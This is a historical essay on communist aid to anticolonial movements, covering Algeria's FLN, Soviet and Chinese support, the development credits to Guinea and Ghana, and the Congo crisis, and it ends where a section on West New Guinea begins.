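On 1 November 1954, just over three months after the Geneva settlement, the National Liberation Front (FLN) began an armed revolt against French rule in Algeria. France had far more at stake there than in Indochina. The historian Matthew Connelly points out in *Taking Off the Cold War Lens* that Algeria had nearly a million European settlers alongside nine million Muslims, and immense reserves of oil and gas. Algeria's northern districts were legally part of France and covered by the North Atlantic Treaty.

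The FLN was not communist. In *The Algerian Revolution and the Communist Bloc*, Asselin (2015) introduces documents from the Algerian national archives and describes the FLN's leaders as nationalists first, who regarded members of the Algerian Communist Party as "counter-revolutionaries". They were still willing to ask communist governments for help. In September 1958 they founded a provisional government in exile, the GPRA (its French initials), under Ferhat Abbas, a moderate. It worked from Cairo and later Tunis, and it wrote about its patrons with unusual frankness in its papers.

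### Help through third countries

Arab governments were the FLN's first important backers. Bouzid (1996), in *Summary of Armament during the 1954 Revolution*, calls Egypt the most reliable ally and credits the Saudi royal family with the first large cash gift. He and other veterans of the FLN's supply service wrote the account without archives, so its figures are approximate. In November 1956 a convoy from Egypt brought about 1,900 guns. Even Turkey, a member of NATO, gave ammunition. Inside Algeria, fighters took most of their early weapons from the French army.

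Communist governments also sent arms in these years but hid their role. The Soviet Union supplied weapons through Syria and Egypt between 1956 and 1958. According to a GPRA letter of September 1960, the armaments minister had just asked the Soviet ambassador in Cairo for a list of these weapons, which suggests that the Algerians did not know exactly what Moscow had given. North Vietnam sent a large quantity of submachine guns that the Viet Minh had captured from the French. *Ordnance* (1996), an internal army history from the People's Army Publishing House, describes how a team in Hanoi disguised the guns as commercial goods and packed them for a Polish ship in the summer of 1958.

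### Why Moscow held back

The Algerians studied Soviet caution closely. The GPRA's *Report attached to 'Development of Relations with Socialist Countries'* (1961) is filed under March 1961 but was probably written before October 1960, because it still discusses how to obtain recognition from Moscow. It says that Soviet leaders saw Algeria only as one aspect of the struggle against imperialism, and that they considered France the weakest link in the Western camp and hoped to encourage it to break free of the United States. It adds that they feared the Americans would replace France if it left Algeria, and that they preferred France because it was the weaker power.

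In the spring of 1958, according to Time's *North Africa*, Soviet Ambassador Sergei Vinogradov told former French premiers at a lunch in Paris that the Kremlin had a vital interest in France keeping its position in the region. He complained that after Geneva the Americans had got South Vietnam and the Chinese had got the north, while "all we Russians got out of it was bills". When one guest suggested that Moscow tell the Algerians to stop fighting, Vinogradov promised to pass the idea on. His reported remarks match the GPRA's analysis, although he was flattering his audience and the magazine had the story second-hand.

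Charles de Gaulle's return to power in June 1958 gave Moscow another reason to wait, because he wanted France to be more independent of Washington. In *Uneasy Allies in Algeria* (1960), the Marxist historian Isaac Deutscher wrote that Khrushchev was more interested in playing de Gaulle against President Eisenhower than in using the Algerian nationalist leader Ferhat Abbas against de Gaulle.

The French Communist Party might have pressed Moscow to do more, but it was ambivalent about Algerian independence. In 1922 it had called for the complete liberation of Algeria, although its branch at Sidi-Bel-Abbès thought a Muslim uprising would be "a dangerous folly". The party dropped the demand in the 1930s, when Moscow wanted France as an ally against Germany. In 1939 its leader, Maurice Thorez, described Algeria as a nation still forming out of Arabs, Berbers, Jews and Europeans, which implied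 that there was not yet an Algerian nation to free. A week after the revolt began, the party accepted that Algeria had a national problem but refused to endorse the attacks. In March 1956 it supported Prime Minister Guy Mollet's request for special powers. The GPRA's analyst thought it did so partly to escape its isolation in French politics and partly to make French foreign policy friendlier to the Soviet Union.

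### China's early recognition

China recognized the GPRA on 22 September 1958, three days after the first Arab governments. North Korea and North Vietnam followed within the week. A 1959 GPRA list of governments that had recognized it also includes Outer Mongolia, but not the Soviet Union or any communist state in Eastern Europe.

China had less to lose than the Soviet Union because it had no diplomatic relations with France and no seat at the United Nations. The GPRA's analyst noticed that the communist states that supported Algeria most openly were mostly outside the UN, and he concluded that they could appeal to peoples while the Soviet Union had to deal with governments. He insisted that this was a division of labour and not an ideological quarrel. By January 1962 the GPRA had changed its mind, and its foreign ministry told its missions that the "divergences" in the socialist camp would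 continue to affect liberation movements.

If China was generous because it was diplomatically isolated, it might become less generous once that isolation ended. The GPRA's *Annex #1 to 'Development of Relations with Socialist Countries'* (1961) warned that Beijing could abandon Algeria if China was admitted to the United Nations or reconciled with France. It recommended sending a head of mission to Beijing quickly to make a break more difficult. France established relations with China in 1964, after Algeria had become independent.

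### The autumn of 1960

De Gaulle offered the Algerians self-determination in September 1959, and in mid-1960 his representatives met the GPRA's at Melun, near Paris. Khrushchev had encouraged the Algerians to go. The talks soon failed, and the GPRA decided to seek all the help it could get from the communist countries. Zhou Enlai was delighted. According to Time, he told Abbas that the only victory at Melun was its failure, and that if the French had made acceptable concessions, the revolution would be dead.

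Abbas travelled to Beijing via Moscow that September. Deutscher writes that officials in Moscow received him almost like an ordinary tourist. In Beijing he rode through crowds in an open car with Zhou, and at the anniversary parade on 1 October he stood at Mao's right hand. Moscow had argued that recognition would be premature because the GPRA administered no definite territory. Zhou answered publicly, claiming that the Algerian army had already freed areas containing more than half the population.

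Abbas also made the GPRA's first formal request for Chinese "volunteers", the name Beijing had used for its troops in Korea. Deutscher reports that Soviet leaders had vetoed an earlier Chinese plan to send some. According to Connelly's *Rethinking the Cold War and Decolonization* (2001), the request prompted Eisenhower to ask his National Security Council whether Chinese intervention would mean war. The council agreed that if communist regulars entered Algeria, the North Atlantic Treaty would oblige the United States to help France.

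Khrushchev met the GPRA's foreign minister, Belkacem Krim, in New York during the General Assembly. He embraced Krim for the cameras and confirmed that this amounted to de facto recognition, which was weaker than the full legal recognition China had given. The Soviet foreign ministry seemed surprised and at first described the step as permission for an Algerian office in Moscow. Abbas stopped in Moscow again on his way home and told two Soviet leaders that their country's power imposed "special duties" on it. The Soviets laid out a red carpet for his departure on 10 October.

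Deutscher and Time both concluded that Khrushchev acted out of fear of being outdone by China. The order of events and the contrast between Abbas's two receptions in Moscow support them, but both were writing within weeks and without documents. Khrushchev also had other reasons to act. After his speech to the General Assembly against colonial rule, continuing to ignore the largest colonial war of the day would have been awkward. Tension over Berlin and the Congo had also left him with less Western goodwill to protect. Chinese competition probably explains the timing of his decision better than the decision itself.

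Khrushchev remained cautious. He kept the veto on volunteers and, according to Deutscher, insisted that the Algerians remain open to negotiations with de Gaulle. Time reported that he offered aid in two stages. The Soviet Union would first ship nonmilitary goods to Tunisia and Morocco, and a freighter soon reached Tunis with tractors, machine tools, clothes and food. Moscow would supply the FLN openly only once the group could hold a piece of Algerian territory, however small.

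### What arrived

The GPRA's *Development of Relations with Socialist Countries since March 19, 1961* (1961) reported that Soviet aid had "materialized" in the form of cash, places for Algerian student pilots in the Soviet Union, and important arms shipments to the fronts on the Tunisian and Moroccan borders. Czechoslovakia, which had long hesitated because of its ties with France, had decided to recognize the GPRA and offered "very substantial support" in weapons and equipment. The memorandum gives no quantities, but it shows that Khrushchev had not kept strictly to his two stages, since the FLN still held no secure territory when the weapons arrived.

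Before this, Soviet help had been modest. In August 1960 the Soviet ambassador in Cairo told the GPRA's armaments minister that the GPRA must arrange its own delivery of the goods Moscow had promised. The minister concluded that the Soviet government wanted no international responsibility. The ambassador did offer supplies from the Soviet Red Cross and trade unions and, from 1961, training for 120 workers and youth camp places for 15 orphans.

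The records of Chinese aid are more specific but hard to reconcile. Bouzid puts a single Chinese delivery to Alexandria in July 1959 at 13,000 tons of weapons, which would be about three-fifths of everything China sent the Viet Minh in four years. He also mentions 20,000 American rifles from China in 1959, but these would weigh only about a hundred tons. The 13,000-ton figure is probably a mistake, or it includes a great deal besides weapons. Time claimed in late 1960 that China had so far supplied only cash, which the FLN used to buy arms on illegal markets in Naples, Hamburg and Antwerp. That seems wrong too, because a GPRA note of November 1960 lists a coming shipment from China of 50,000 magazines for rifles and machine guns, 2,000 shovels, 2,000 pickaxes and five tons of dried pepper.

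Bouzid's record of the truck convoys from Egypt to the Tunisian border gives another measure of the supply. The last column is calculated from his figures, assuming that every truck was full.

| Year | Return trips a month | Trucks on each trip | Tons a month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1957 and 1958 | 2 | six of 10 tons | 120 |
| 1959 | 6 | six of 10 tons and six of 25 tons | 1,260 |
| 1960 | 2 | six of 10 tons | 120 |
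| 1961 | 4 | six, size not given | 240 if 10-ton trucks |
| 1962 | 4 | twelve, size not given | 480 if 10-ton trucks |

Elsewhere he says that the convoys of 1960 to 1962 carried 300 to 400 tons a month, so the table is only a rough guide. Still, its high figure for 1959 is consistent with a large Chinese delivery, and the later rise is consistent with the GPRA's report of Soviet and Czechoslovak arms.

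Smaller communist states also offered aid. In early 1962, Albania offered clothing and food worth 500,000 leks, eight hospital beds and five scholarships, according to the GPRA's *Material Assistance* (1962). The largest offer came after the fighting had ended. That April, The Press (1962), a New Zealand newspaper, repeated a London report that Czechoslovakia would equip two divisions of 12,000 men each, with fifty tanks, and extend credits of more than £26 million in cash and goods.

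### Making use of Western fear

The GPRA wanted Western governments to worry about its communist ties, but not so much that they gave up on it. In *Our Foreign Policy*, a note of 4 October 1960, it told its missions how to answer anxious Western and neutral diplomats. They were to say that the FLN was still a democratic nationalist movement, that it was accepting Soviet help for the same reasons that Britain and the United States had allied with Stalin against Hitler, and that a fairer Western attitude was the best way to keep an oppressed people from "sliding toward the socialist camp". The GPRA also announced in the note that it would treat Western states as hostile unless they stopped supporting France.

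The GPRA's analyst more bluntly called its use of communist contacts until then "verbal blackmail". He disapproved because it had made Moscow doubt the Algerians without getting much from the West. A threat to turn east carried little weight while the East offered so little help, and recognition and arms made it more believable. The GPRA's *Confidential Note to the Heads of Missions and Delegations* (1962), sent in January, observed that the two blocs always saw countries seeking their freedom as a strategic and economic battleground. It therefore called for the GPRA's missions to state its positions on world issues clearly.

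Tunisia's pro-Western president, Habib Bourguiba, gave the same warning. In October 1960 he sent his son to Paris to say that without French concessions the FLN would turn to the communists and drag Tunisia with it. De Gaulle did not receive him, but the Americans paid more attention. The GPRA's armaments minister, Abdelhafid Boussouf, met the US ambassador in Tunis in the spring of 1961 and came away believing that Washington wanted a compromise that would keep communists out. He then told the Chinese ambassador about it, according to the GPRA's *Notes of Meeting between Boussouf, Benaouda, and Belhocine and the Chinese Ambassador* (1961).

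Eisenhower and Dulles might have pressed France to settle without this tactic, even if the FLN had never sent anyone to Beijing. Connelly argues that they favoured faster decolonization partly for reasons unrelated to the Soviet Union. They feared a wider conflict between the West and what Dulles called "the great mass of mankind which is non-white and non-European".

The GPRA kept considerable freedom from its patrons. In Beijing, Abbas declared that the Algerians would refuse on principle to negotiate with de Gaulle. Six months later, his colleagues told the Chinese ambassador that they would soon announce their willingness to talk. The ambassador did not object, and advised them to continue the struggle during negotiations.

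### The border fences

Most of the weapons never reached the fighters inside Algeria. From 1957 France closed the frontiers with electrified fences and minefields, the Morice and Challe lines, while its navy watched the coast. The FLN shelled the fences and blew gaps in them with long tubes of explosive made in its workshops, but Bouzid admits that none of this opened a passage safe enough for regular supply. Some arms went around through the Sahara, or from the port of Conakry in Guinea through Mali by truck and camel, and prominent travellers carried others in their luggage, but these routes could not supply an army.

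According to French figures from late 1960, reported by Time, only 7,600 FLN regulars remained in Algeria, down from 16,000 two years earlier. Another 18,000 stood ready in Tunisia and 8,000 were in Morocco. If these numbers are right, the fences were keeping more than three-quarters of the FLN's regular soldiers out of Algeria. The French command wanted to look successful and may have undercounted the men inside, but Bouzid's admission supports the same conclusion.

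The Viet Minh, by contrast, had opened the road to China with its border campaign of 1950, and artillery brought along that road helped it win the decisive battle of Dien Bien Phu. Communist arms could not produce a similar victory in Algeria, however many were unloaded at Alexandria.

### A diplomatic or a military victory

France and the GPRA signed a ceasefire at Evian in March 1962, and Algeria became independent in July. In *A Diplomatic Revolution*, Connelly argues that the FLN had pursued independence on the world stage from the start, and that it won there and not on the battlefield. Clancy-Smith (2012), in *The End of Empire and the Transnational System*, identifies three paradoxes around which Connelly built the book. One concerns globalization in general, and the other two bear directly on the war. France's bargaining position weakened as it grew stronger militarily. France also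 drew in more of the outside world by insisting that Algeria was a purely internal matter.

In 1960 French forces bombarded two Moroccan villages, and King Mohammed V ordered two French consulates near the border to close. Time magazine suspected that his stronger motive was to stop the consulates from watching FLN men and arms cross the frontier. He was also angry with France over Mauritania. Whatever his reasons, the bombardment gave him a pretext, and France lost a useful means of watching the border.

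The GPRA's leaders would have agreed with much of Connelly's argument. Their *Report from the General Secretary, 'Our Diplomatic Action'* (1960) called diplomacy one of "our best assets" and predicted that de Gaulle would try to cut off foreign support to negotiate with an isolated opponent. Recognition by China and then by the Soviet Union made the GPRA harder to isolate. On Connelly's account, communist help mattered less for the weapons than for the standing it gave the GPRA and the alarm it caused in Washington.

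There is also a strong case that the FLN's soldiers mattered to the outcome. The General Assembly had debated Algeria four times by the end of 1959 without ending the war, and in late 1960 Deutscher found little support there for a referendum under its supervision. De Gaulle had to deal with the FLN because it was still fighting after six years. Even the army stranded in Tunisia and Morocco tied down French troops, who had to guard the fences against it. The claim that France had won militarily calls for some caution because it comes largely from French officers. An article in War on the Rocks warns that they wrote to justify their actions and to persuade sceptical civilians.

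The timing of the Soviet turn does not show how much it contributed. Khrushchev recognized the GPRA after the talks at Melun failed and before the talks that succeeded, but in between, in January 1961, about three-quarters of French voters approved self-determination for Algeria. The fighting inside Algeria probably made the war too great a burden for France to continue indefinitely, while diplomacy made it harder for France to choose a more pliable negotiating partner or a settlement short of independence. Communist support helped the diplomacy more than the fighting.

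Weapons from abroad had their greatest military effect after the French had stopped fighting. In the summer of 1962, the well-equipped army based on the borders backed Ahmed Ben Bella, one of the FLN's founders, against the provisional government (GPRA), which had obtained many of the army's weapons. The units that had fought inside Algeria for years were too weak to keep the border army out of Algiers. Ben Bella's government banned the Algerian Communist Party that November, but the Soviet Union continued to help him, and Algeria was soon training guerrillas from other colonies.

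## Guinea, Ghana and the Congo, 1958 to 1966

The FLN had asked communist governments mainly for recognition and weapons. Newly independent states usually needed money, engineers and buyers for their crops. Soviet leaders thought they could provide all three to Guinea and Ghana, and for two or three years did so on generous terms. In the Congo, the new prime minister, Patrice Lumumba, needed military help within weeks, and the Soviet Union had almost no way of getting it to him.

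### The Soviet offer

Iandolo (2012), in *The rise and fall of the ‘Soviet Model of Development’*, uses Russian, Ghanaian and British archives to reconstruct what Moscow proposed. Soviet loans carried low interest, and repayment usually began only when the project was finished. Borrowers could pay in their own currency or in goods such as cocoa, cotton and rice, and the Soviet Union asked for no share of ownership or profits. These terms were an advantage to countries short of dollars. In 1955 the British Foreign Office called the loans a "sinister new phenomenon very attractive to small countries".

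The loans came with a plan for putting the non-capitalist path into practice. The Soviet state committee for foreign economic contacts based this plan on experience in Central Asia and the Caucasus. Recipients were supposed to set up state farms and public industry, nationalize existing firms, and keep most foreign capital out.

The economist W. Arthur Lewis, who advised Ghana's leader Kwame Nkrumah until 1959, recommended giving foreign investors unrestricted access for at least five to ten years so that they would build factories producing for export.

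### Guinea

In September 1958 France let its African colonies vote on whether to join a new French Community. Only Guinea voted no, and it became independent on 2 October under Sékou Touré. France retaliated, and most French officials and residents soon left, taking what they could and destroying some of what remained. French companies, by far Guinea's largest trading partners, stopped doing business there.

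Touré at first hoped to get help from both blocs rather than depend on Moscow. He pressed Washington for recognition, but the Americans hesitated because France was lobbying them. In March 1959 he accepted two shiploads of free weapons and 18 advisers from Czechoslovakia. By August he had also signed a trade treaty and a credit agreement with the Soviet Union. The credit was for 140 million roubles, about $35 million at the official rate, and Guinea would repay it in goods over 12 years at 2.5 per cent interest.

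Soviet specialists were to draw up the list of projects and supervise the work, which gave them a larger role than in earlier agreements with poor countries. Before signing the agreement, a Guinean delegation toured Soviet Azerbaijan, which, like Guinea, was largely Muslim, to see what their country might become. By the end of 1959, Soviet and East European experts held many of the posts in defence, industry and communications that the French had left. Soviet visitors reported that collective farms were spreading and that Touré's party was copying the structure of the Soviet Communist Party.

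In March 1960 Guinea left the franc zone and printed its own currency, which it could not convert into any other. Barter with socialist countries became its only source of many basic goods. Soviet officials doubted that the currency change was wise, but Moscow bought more Guinean coffee and fruit and enlarged its credit to Guinea until, in Iandolo's judgement, it was paying for almost all of Touré's development plan.

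Touré insisted on spending part of the money on a large stadium, a presidential palace and the refurbishment of Conakry airport. Soviet officials considered these prestige projects a waste and blamed rising costs and delays on Guinean inexperience. The Guineans had reason to complain too, because some of the Soviet farm machinery was badly made or unsuited to the country.

Touré hoped for more money from Moscow in 1961, but it committed little, and he began to approach the Americans and the French. In December he expelled the Soviet ambassador, Daniil Solod, whom he accused of taking part in a plot against him. Solod was one of Moscow's most experienced envoys and had been ambassador in Cairo at the time of the 1955 arms sale.

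Soviet aid shrank in 1962 to a few building projects. That October, during the Cuban missile crisis, Touré refused to let Soviet aircraft bound for Cuba land in Guinea, even though the Soviet Union had put money into Conakry airport. Khrushchev was angry and, according to Iandolo, gave Guinea no more aid. The two governments later repaired relations, and by 1971 Soviet warships were calling regularly at Conakry, but Soviet credits and experts had given Moscow little control over Touré.

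### Ghana and its two sets of lenders

Ghana had more to lose by turning to Moscow. It had gained independence from Britain on good terms in March 1957, and Nkrumah wanted British and American money for a hydroelectric dam on the Volta River. Both governments told him he could expect aid only if he kept his distance from the socialist bloc. For two years Ghana gave Soviet envoys polite, vague replies. When it accepted a Soviet ambassador in April 1959, it limited the size of his embassy, as London and Washington had advised.

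Ghana also earned most of its foreign revenue from cocoa, which a London-based company sold on its behalf. In 1959 the Soviet Union offered to exchange machinery for cocoa. The company did not object to the sale, but it insisted on setting the price itself instead of letting the two governments agree on one in advance. This made barter almost impossible, so Moscow had to pay in hard currency.

Nkrumah gained more personal power in 1960, when Ghana became a republic with him as president. In August he accepted a Soviet credit of 160 million roubles, or $40 million, at 2.5 per cent interest. The Soviet Union also agreed to trade machinery for cocoa, which it would value above the market price. Events in the Congo then made Nkrumah more suspicious of the United States. He visited the Soviet Union between July and September 1961, and in November he accepted a second credit of 38 million roubles,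 worth about $42 million because the Soviet government had revalued the rouble that January.

Nkrumah also got his Volta dam. President John F. Kennedy approved American loans for it in December 1961, despite misgivings about Nkrumah's friendship with Moscow. American officials remembered that the Soviet Union had taken over the financing of Egypt's Aswan dam after Washington withdrew its offer in 1956. The World Bank, the United States and Britain together lent Ghana nearly $100 million for the Volta project, and Ghana paid about as much again itself. Western lending for the project therefore exceeded the two Soviet credits combined, about $82 million. The gap in what Ghana actually received was probably wider, since several Soviet projects were never finished.

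Nkrumah's bargaining worked to a degree. The possibility that Moscow would step in probably helped him secure the dam. But while he waited for Western money, he had to avoid offending its lenders, and Iandolo finds that American pressure kept Ghana from taking more radical positions abroad during the Congo crisis.

### The Congo appeals for help

The Belgian Congo became independent on 30 June 1960 after hasty negotiations. A Soviet delegation attended the celebrations and quickly agreed to establish diplomatic relations. On 5 July the Congolese army mutinied over low pay and the Belgian officers who still commanded it. In the second week of July Belgium flew in paratroopers, saying it had to protect its citizens. Moïse Tshombe then declared the mineral-rich province of Katanga independent, with the support of Belgian mining companies and troops. Less than two weeks after independence, Lumumba's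 government had no army it could rely on to recover the province.

On 12 July Lumumba's deputy premier, Antoine Gizenga, and his foreign and defence ministers made the first appeal to Washington, requesting American troops. In its *Telegram From the Department of State to the Embassy in the Congo*, the State Department asked that day whether Lumumba and the president, Joseph Kasavubu, might disavow the request. They soon did. According to the *Memorandum of Discussion at the 451st Meeting of the National Security Council*, they told the United Nations that they wanted its help against Belgium rather than help restoring order.

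The Security Council sent a UN force and called on Belgium to withdraw. But Dag Hammarskjöld, the secretary-general, refused to let the force fight the Katangan secessionists. In late July Lumumba travelled to the United States and met the secretary of state, Christian Herter. The Press reported that he called the meeting "very fruitful" and angrily denied secretly meeting the Soviet ambassador to Canada. He returned without American military help.

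Khrushchev had meanwhile hinted in public that Soviet forces might intervene, but was careful not to promise it. Iandolo thinks he was gambling that the UN would make Belgium leave Katanga and that he could claim the credit without using force. The State Department's *Editorial Note* records that on 21 July Herter publicly called the Soviet threats "recklessly irresponsible". American officials were less worried in private. According to the *Memorandum of Discussion at the 452d Meeting of the National Security Council*, one of them doubted that Soviet troops would come. Others pointed out that American planes could refuel in Rome, Cairo and Morocco, and that the Soviets would find the journey harder.

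At first Khrushchev also hoped to use the UN force. Mazov, in *USSR and the UN Military Operation in the Congo 1960—1964*, explains that Nkrumah wanted African states to run the operation and that Khrushchev expected an African force to protect Lumumba. Soviet civilian planes flew Ghana's UN troops from Accra to Leopoldville, the Congolese capital. When the force took no action against Katanga, the Soviet government demanded on 6 August that the UN replace the force's command.

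Lumumba now decided to retake the breakaway provinces with his own soldiers, and in mid-August he asked Moscow for transport. The Soviet Union sent trucks by sea and prepared ten aircraft, but the planes could not reach the Congo without refuelling. On 25 August the US embassy in Athens reported that Moscow had asked Greece to let them through, describing their cargo as food. Greece agreed on condition that it could inspect the planes.

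According to the *Telegram From the Department of State to the Mission at the United Nations*, the State Department complimented the Greeks, alerted Italy and Turkey in case Moscow tried another route, and told its mission to ask Hammarskjöld how the UN could tighten inspections at Congolese airports. Belgian officials suspected that Lumumba wanted the planes to carry troops to Katanga.

Lumumba's offensive in South Kasai, another secessionist region, began before the ten planes were due in Athens on 29 August. Omniatlas' *Sub-Saharan Africa 1960*, a historical atlas, dates the offensive to 23 to 27 August and describes 2,000 government troops with Soviet advisers and equipment. The planes cannot have carried the troops into the first attack, though the trucks and other Soviet aircraft may have helped. The soldiers killed many civilians there, which lost Lumumba support in the capital and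 at the UN.

### Removal and murder

On 5 September Kasavubu dismissed Lumumba as prime minister, but Lumumba refused to go. UN troops then closed the country's airports to all non-UN traffic. According to Iandolo, the Americans had obtained the authority for this from Hammarskjöld. The closure ended the Soviet airlift and made it much harder for Lumumba to bring loyal soldiers to the capital. On 14 September the army's chief of staff, Joseph Mobutu, seized power and ordered Soviet and Czechoslovak diplomats to leave within 48 hours.

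The United States had been working against Lumumba since August, as the State Department's *Editorial Note* on its covert programmes acknowledges. It funded his opponents and, after Mobutu's coup, the new government. Eisenhower's remarks at a meeting on 18 August became the authority for plans to assassinate Lumumba. The CIA sent a scientist to Leopoldville with biological materials for the assassination, but by then UN guards and an outer ring of Mobutu's soldiers surrounded Lumumba's residence, and CIA officers could not reach him.

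Lumumba escaped on 27 November, and Mobutu's forces recaptured him on 1 December. On 17 January 1961 his captors sent him to Katanga, where Katangan soldiers and a Belgian officer killed him and two companions the same day. The killings became public only on 13 February.

Historians took decades to learn the extent of the American role. According to an article published by the CIA, the official volumes of documents on the Congo that appeared in the early 1990s contained very little about the agency's operations there.

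### Why Moscow could not reach him

The Congo was some 4,000 miles from the Soviet Union, which had no bases outside Eastern Europe, no navy able to operate so far away and few aircraft suitable for a long airlift. *Imbalance of power*, a study of the Soviet role in the crisis, concludes that Moscow lacked the military means to keep Lumumba's government in power. Even the ten planes it could send needed Greek permission to make the journey and UN permission to land and take off there.

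Fear of a wider war also mattered. In September Khrushchev privately urged Nkrumah to put Ghana's UN contingent at Lumumba's disposal. Distance kept Khrushchev from sending an army of his own, but it was a smaller obstacle here because the Ghanaian soldiers were already in the Congo. Mazov argues that Nkrumah could not act without Soviet military support, which Khrushchev did not promise. Namikas, in *Battleground Africa*, finds that both superpowers wanted to avoid a major confrontation, although each misunderstood the other's goals and feared looking weak. Khrushchev's caution probably explains why he would not support the Ghanaian troops.

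Khrushchev attacked the UN instead. He was crossing the Atlantic to address the General Assembly when he heard about Mobutu's coup, and Telepneva writes that he spent the rest of the voyage working on proposals to reform the UN secretariat. After Lumumba's death became known, the Soviet government demanded that the UN end its Congo operation within a month and remove Hammarskjöld. The great majority of members disagreed. By the spring of 1961 the African governments most sympathetic to Lumumba had withdrawn their troops from the UN force, which ended any Soviet influence over it.

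### Whether the appeal to Moscow hastened Lumumba's fall

The case that Lumumba brought about his own fall by turning to Moscow rests mainly on the timing. According to the State Department's note, his request for Soviet aircraft and trucks confirmed "the worst fears" of American policymakers. Within days, Eisenhower's advisers were discussing his removal, and by 27 August Allen Dulles, the director of the CIA, was calling it an urgent and prime objective. Because the planes were coming, Washington also pressed for UN control of the airports about ten days before the UN closed them, a closure that hurt Lumumba more than the planes had helped him.

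But Lumumba had powerful enemies before he asked Moscow for anything. According to the same State Department note, the United States was supporting rival politicians before independence, and American officials already considered him dangerous and pro-communist. Dulles described Lumumba to the National Security Council as especially anti-Western in mid-July, before any Soviet aircraft had reached him. Belgium supported the Katangan secession because it had interests there, and the men who killed Lumumba were fighting for that secession. Kasavubu, a political rival, had his own reasons to dismiss him, including the killings in South Kasai.

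Lumumba's appeal for Soviet help probably hastened his removal by weeks or months and made Washington more determined to keep him from returning. It is much less likely that he would have stayed in power if he had not made it. He had little chance of governing while Belgium kept Katanga, his richest province, out of his reach, and neither the Americans nor the UN would recover it for him. His mistake was to accept Soviet help that alarmed his opponents when Moscow could not send enough to protect him.

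### The turn to covert help

Gizenga, who had asked for American troops in July, set up a rival government in the eastern city of Stanleyville after Lumumba's arrest. Moscow gave him money but would not risk sending supplies openly through the blockade around his province. It tried to persuade its allies to run the blockade instead. The easiest route ran through Sudan, whose government refused to let the supplies pass. In 1961 Soviet and Czechoslovak intelligence officers secretly worked together to support him.

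This cost little and avoided a direct clash with the United States, but it did not keep Gizenga in power. The United States was also using covert methods, and it could work openly with the government in the capital. In June 1961 Kennedy approved a fund to help elect a pro-American prime minister when the Congolese parliament met, and in August parliament approved a mostly moderate government under Cyrille Adoula. By January 1962 Lumumba's remaining supporters had lost.

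The American covert programme in the Congo was fairly cheap. The State Department puts its approved budget for 1960 to 1968 at $11.7 million, less than a third of the first Soviet credit to Ghana. Washington also had a friendly government in the Congolese capital, an advantage Moscow could not gain by lending more to Ghana or Guinea.

Soviet officials later used secret contacts and small payments in the Portuguese colonies as well. The movements they supported there had secure bases across the border and, unlike Gizenga, did not have to hold a capital.

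### Why the development model disappointed both sides

In Ghana the Soviet effort shrank after 1961 to two main projects, a chain of state farms and a fishing complex at the new port of Tema. When Soviet experts presented their farm plan in early 1962, the Ghanaian government thought it cost too much and involved too few Soviet staff. Moscow reduced the cost but would not guarantee managers for all the farms. In late 1963 Nkrumah's ministers complained that the Tema complex was nowhere near complete and that nobody had worked out its exact cost. The Soviet Union also trained fewer Ghanaian officers, and in 1964 it declined to help set up an investment bank.

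Iandolo gives two reasons for the retreat. The first was that aid cost more and achieved less than Soviet planners had expected, and they blamed the African leaders for this. They accused Nkrumah and Touré of "personalistic" policies and a poor understanding of socialism, and they distrusted Nkrumah's habit of calling his own version "Nkrumaism". The second reason was the Congo. Khrushchev had wanted other countries to copy Ghana and Guinea, but if the United States would use force or money to prevent this, the two examples were not worth the spending. In March 1963 the KGB added to these worries by reporting that the Kennedy administration was combining more flexible military forces with a new programme of development aid.

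Iandolo appears to misread one pair of figures on the Soviet retreat. He concludes that Moscow became much less generous to Ghana after the Congo crisis by comparing a credit of 160 million roubles in 1960 with one of 38 million in 1961. But one new rouble replaced ten old ones in January 1961, so the second credit was worth slightly more than the first. Soviet negotiators did bargain harder over cocoa that year, and his evidence from 1962 onwards is stronger. This suggests that Soviet leaders lost confidence gradually, as bills and delays accumulated, and that the shock of Lumumba's fall was only part of the reason.

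The complaints about African leaders should also be read with caution, because they come from officials who had to explain why their own plan was failing. Mazov concludes in *A Distant Front in the Cold War* that the Soviet Union lost the contest in West Africa largely through ignorance of the region. Stalin's purges had left Moscow with few Africa specialists. Soviet planners expected quick results from methods that had taken decades in Central Asia, where the state could also use force. Nkrumah and Touré were free to take the money and ignore the advice, and often did.

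Soviet leaders concluded that future allies should be Marxists, or at least look like them, and that the Soviet Union needed armed forces it could send to distant countries. Khrushchev said it would not be bad to have a navy that could sail to Cuba or Africa, as American squadrons did. When the Soviet Union returned to Africa on a large scale in the 1970s, it relied much more on weapons than on state farms.

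On 24 February 1966, while Nkrumah was travelling in Asia, Ghanaian army and police officers overthrew him. The new government expelled Soviet advisers and technicians, abandoned many of their projects and turned to Western lenders. Moscow could not protect Nkrumah, just as it had been unable to protect Lumumba. He took refuge in Guinea, where Touré named him co-president. The Volta dam, which he had inaugurated a month before the coup, continued to supply Ghana with electricity.

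## West New Guinea, 1960 to 1969

By the summer of 1962, Khrushchev had sent dozens of warships and bombers, some with Soviet crews, to Indonesia, which wanted to take West New Guinea from the Netherlands. The Dutch agreed that August to give up the colony. They had promised its Papuan inhabitants self-determination, but the territory passed to Indonesia without a free vote.

### Indonesia's claim and the Papuans' claim

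When Indonesia became independent in 1949, the Netherlands kept the western half of New Guinea. Indonesia's president, Sukarno, called it West Irian and argued that his country had inherited the whole of the Dutch East Indies. According to Saltford's *The United Nations, West Papua and the Act of Free Choice*, the Dutch replied that they had governed the territory together with the rest of the Indies only because they had so few people there. They also argued that most Papuans were Melanesian and had closer ties to the Australian-ruled half of the island than to Indonesia.

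Ooms (2014) thinks the Netherlands held on to West New Guinea for prestige, in *Het Nieuw-Guineaconflict in nieuw perspectief*, which uses Dutch naval intelligence files. But by the late 1950s the Netherlands was also preparing to leave. It set up elected regional councils from 1959 and trained Papuans to take over the administration, and internal documents show that it planned an independent state by 1970. The territory officially raised its own flag on 1 December 1961 and took the name West Papua. The historian Pieter Drooglever saw these steps as the unmistakable beginning of a Papuan state, according to Scoop's *Sham Vote Thwarted West Papua's Self-Determination*.

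In September 1961 the Dutch offered to hand the territory to a United Nations administration, which would stay until the Papuans were ready to decide their own future. Most members of the General Assembly voted for this proposal, the Luns Plan, but it fell short of the required two-thirds majority.

An opponent of colonial rule could therefore have supported either Indonesia or the Papuans. Khrushchev easily chose Indonesia, which had some 90 million people and valuable raw materials and lay between two oceans. The Netherlands, which sponsored the Papuans, was a colonial power and a member of NATO. When Khrushchev discussed the territory with Indonesian ministers in January 1961, nobody in the Soviet transcript mentioned what the Papuans wanted.

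### Soviet credits and weapons

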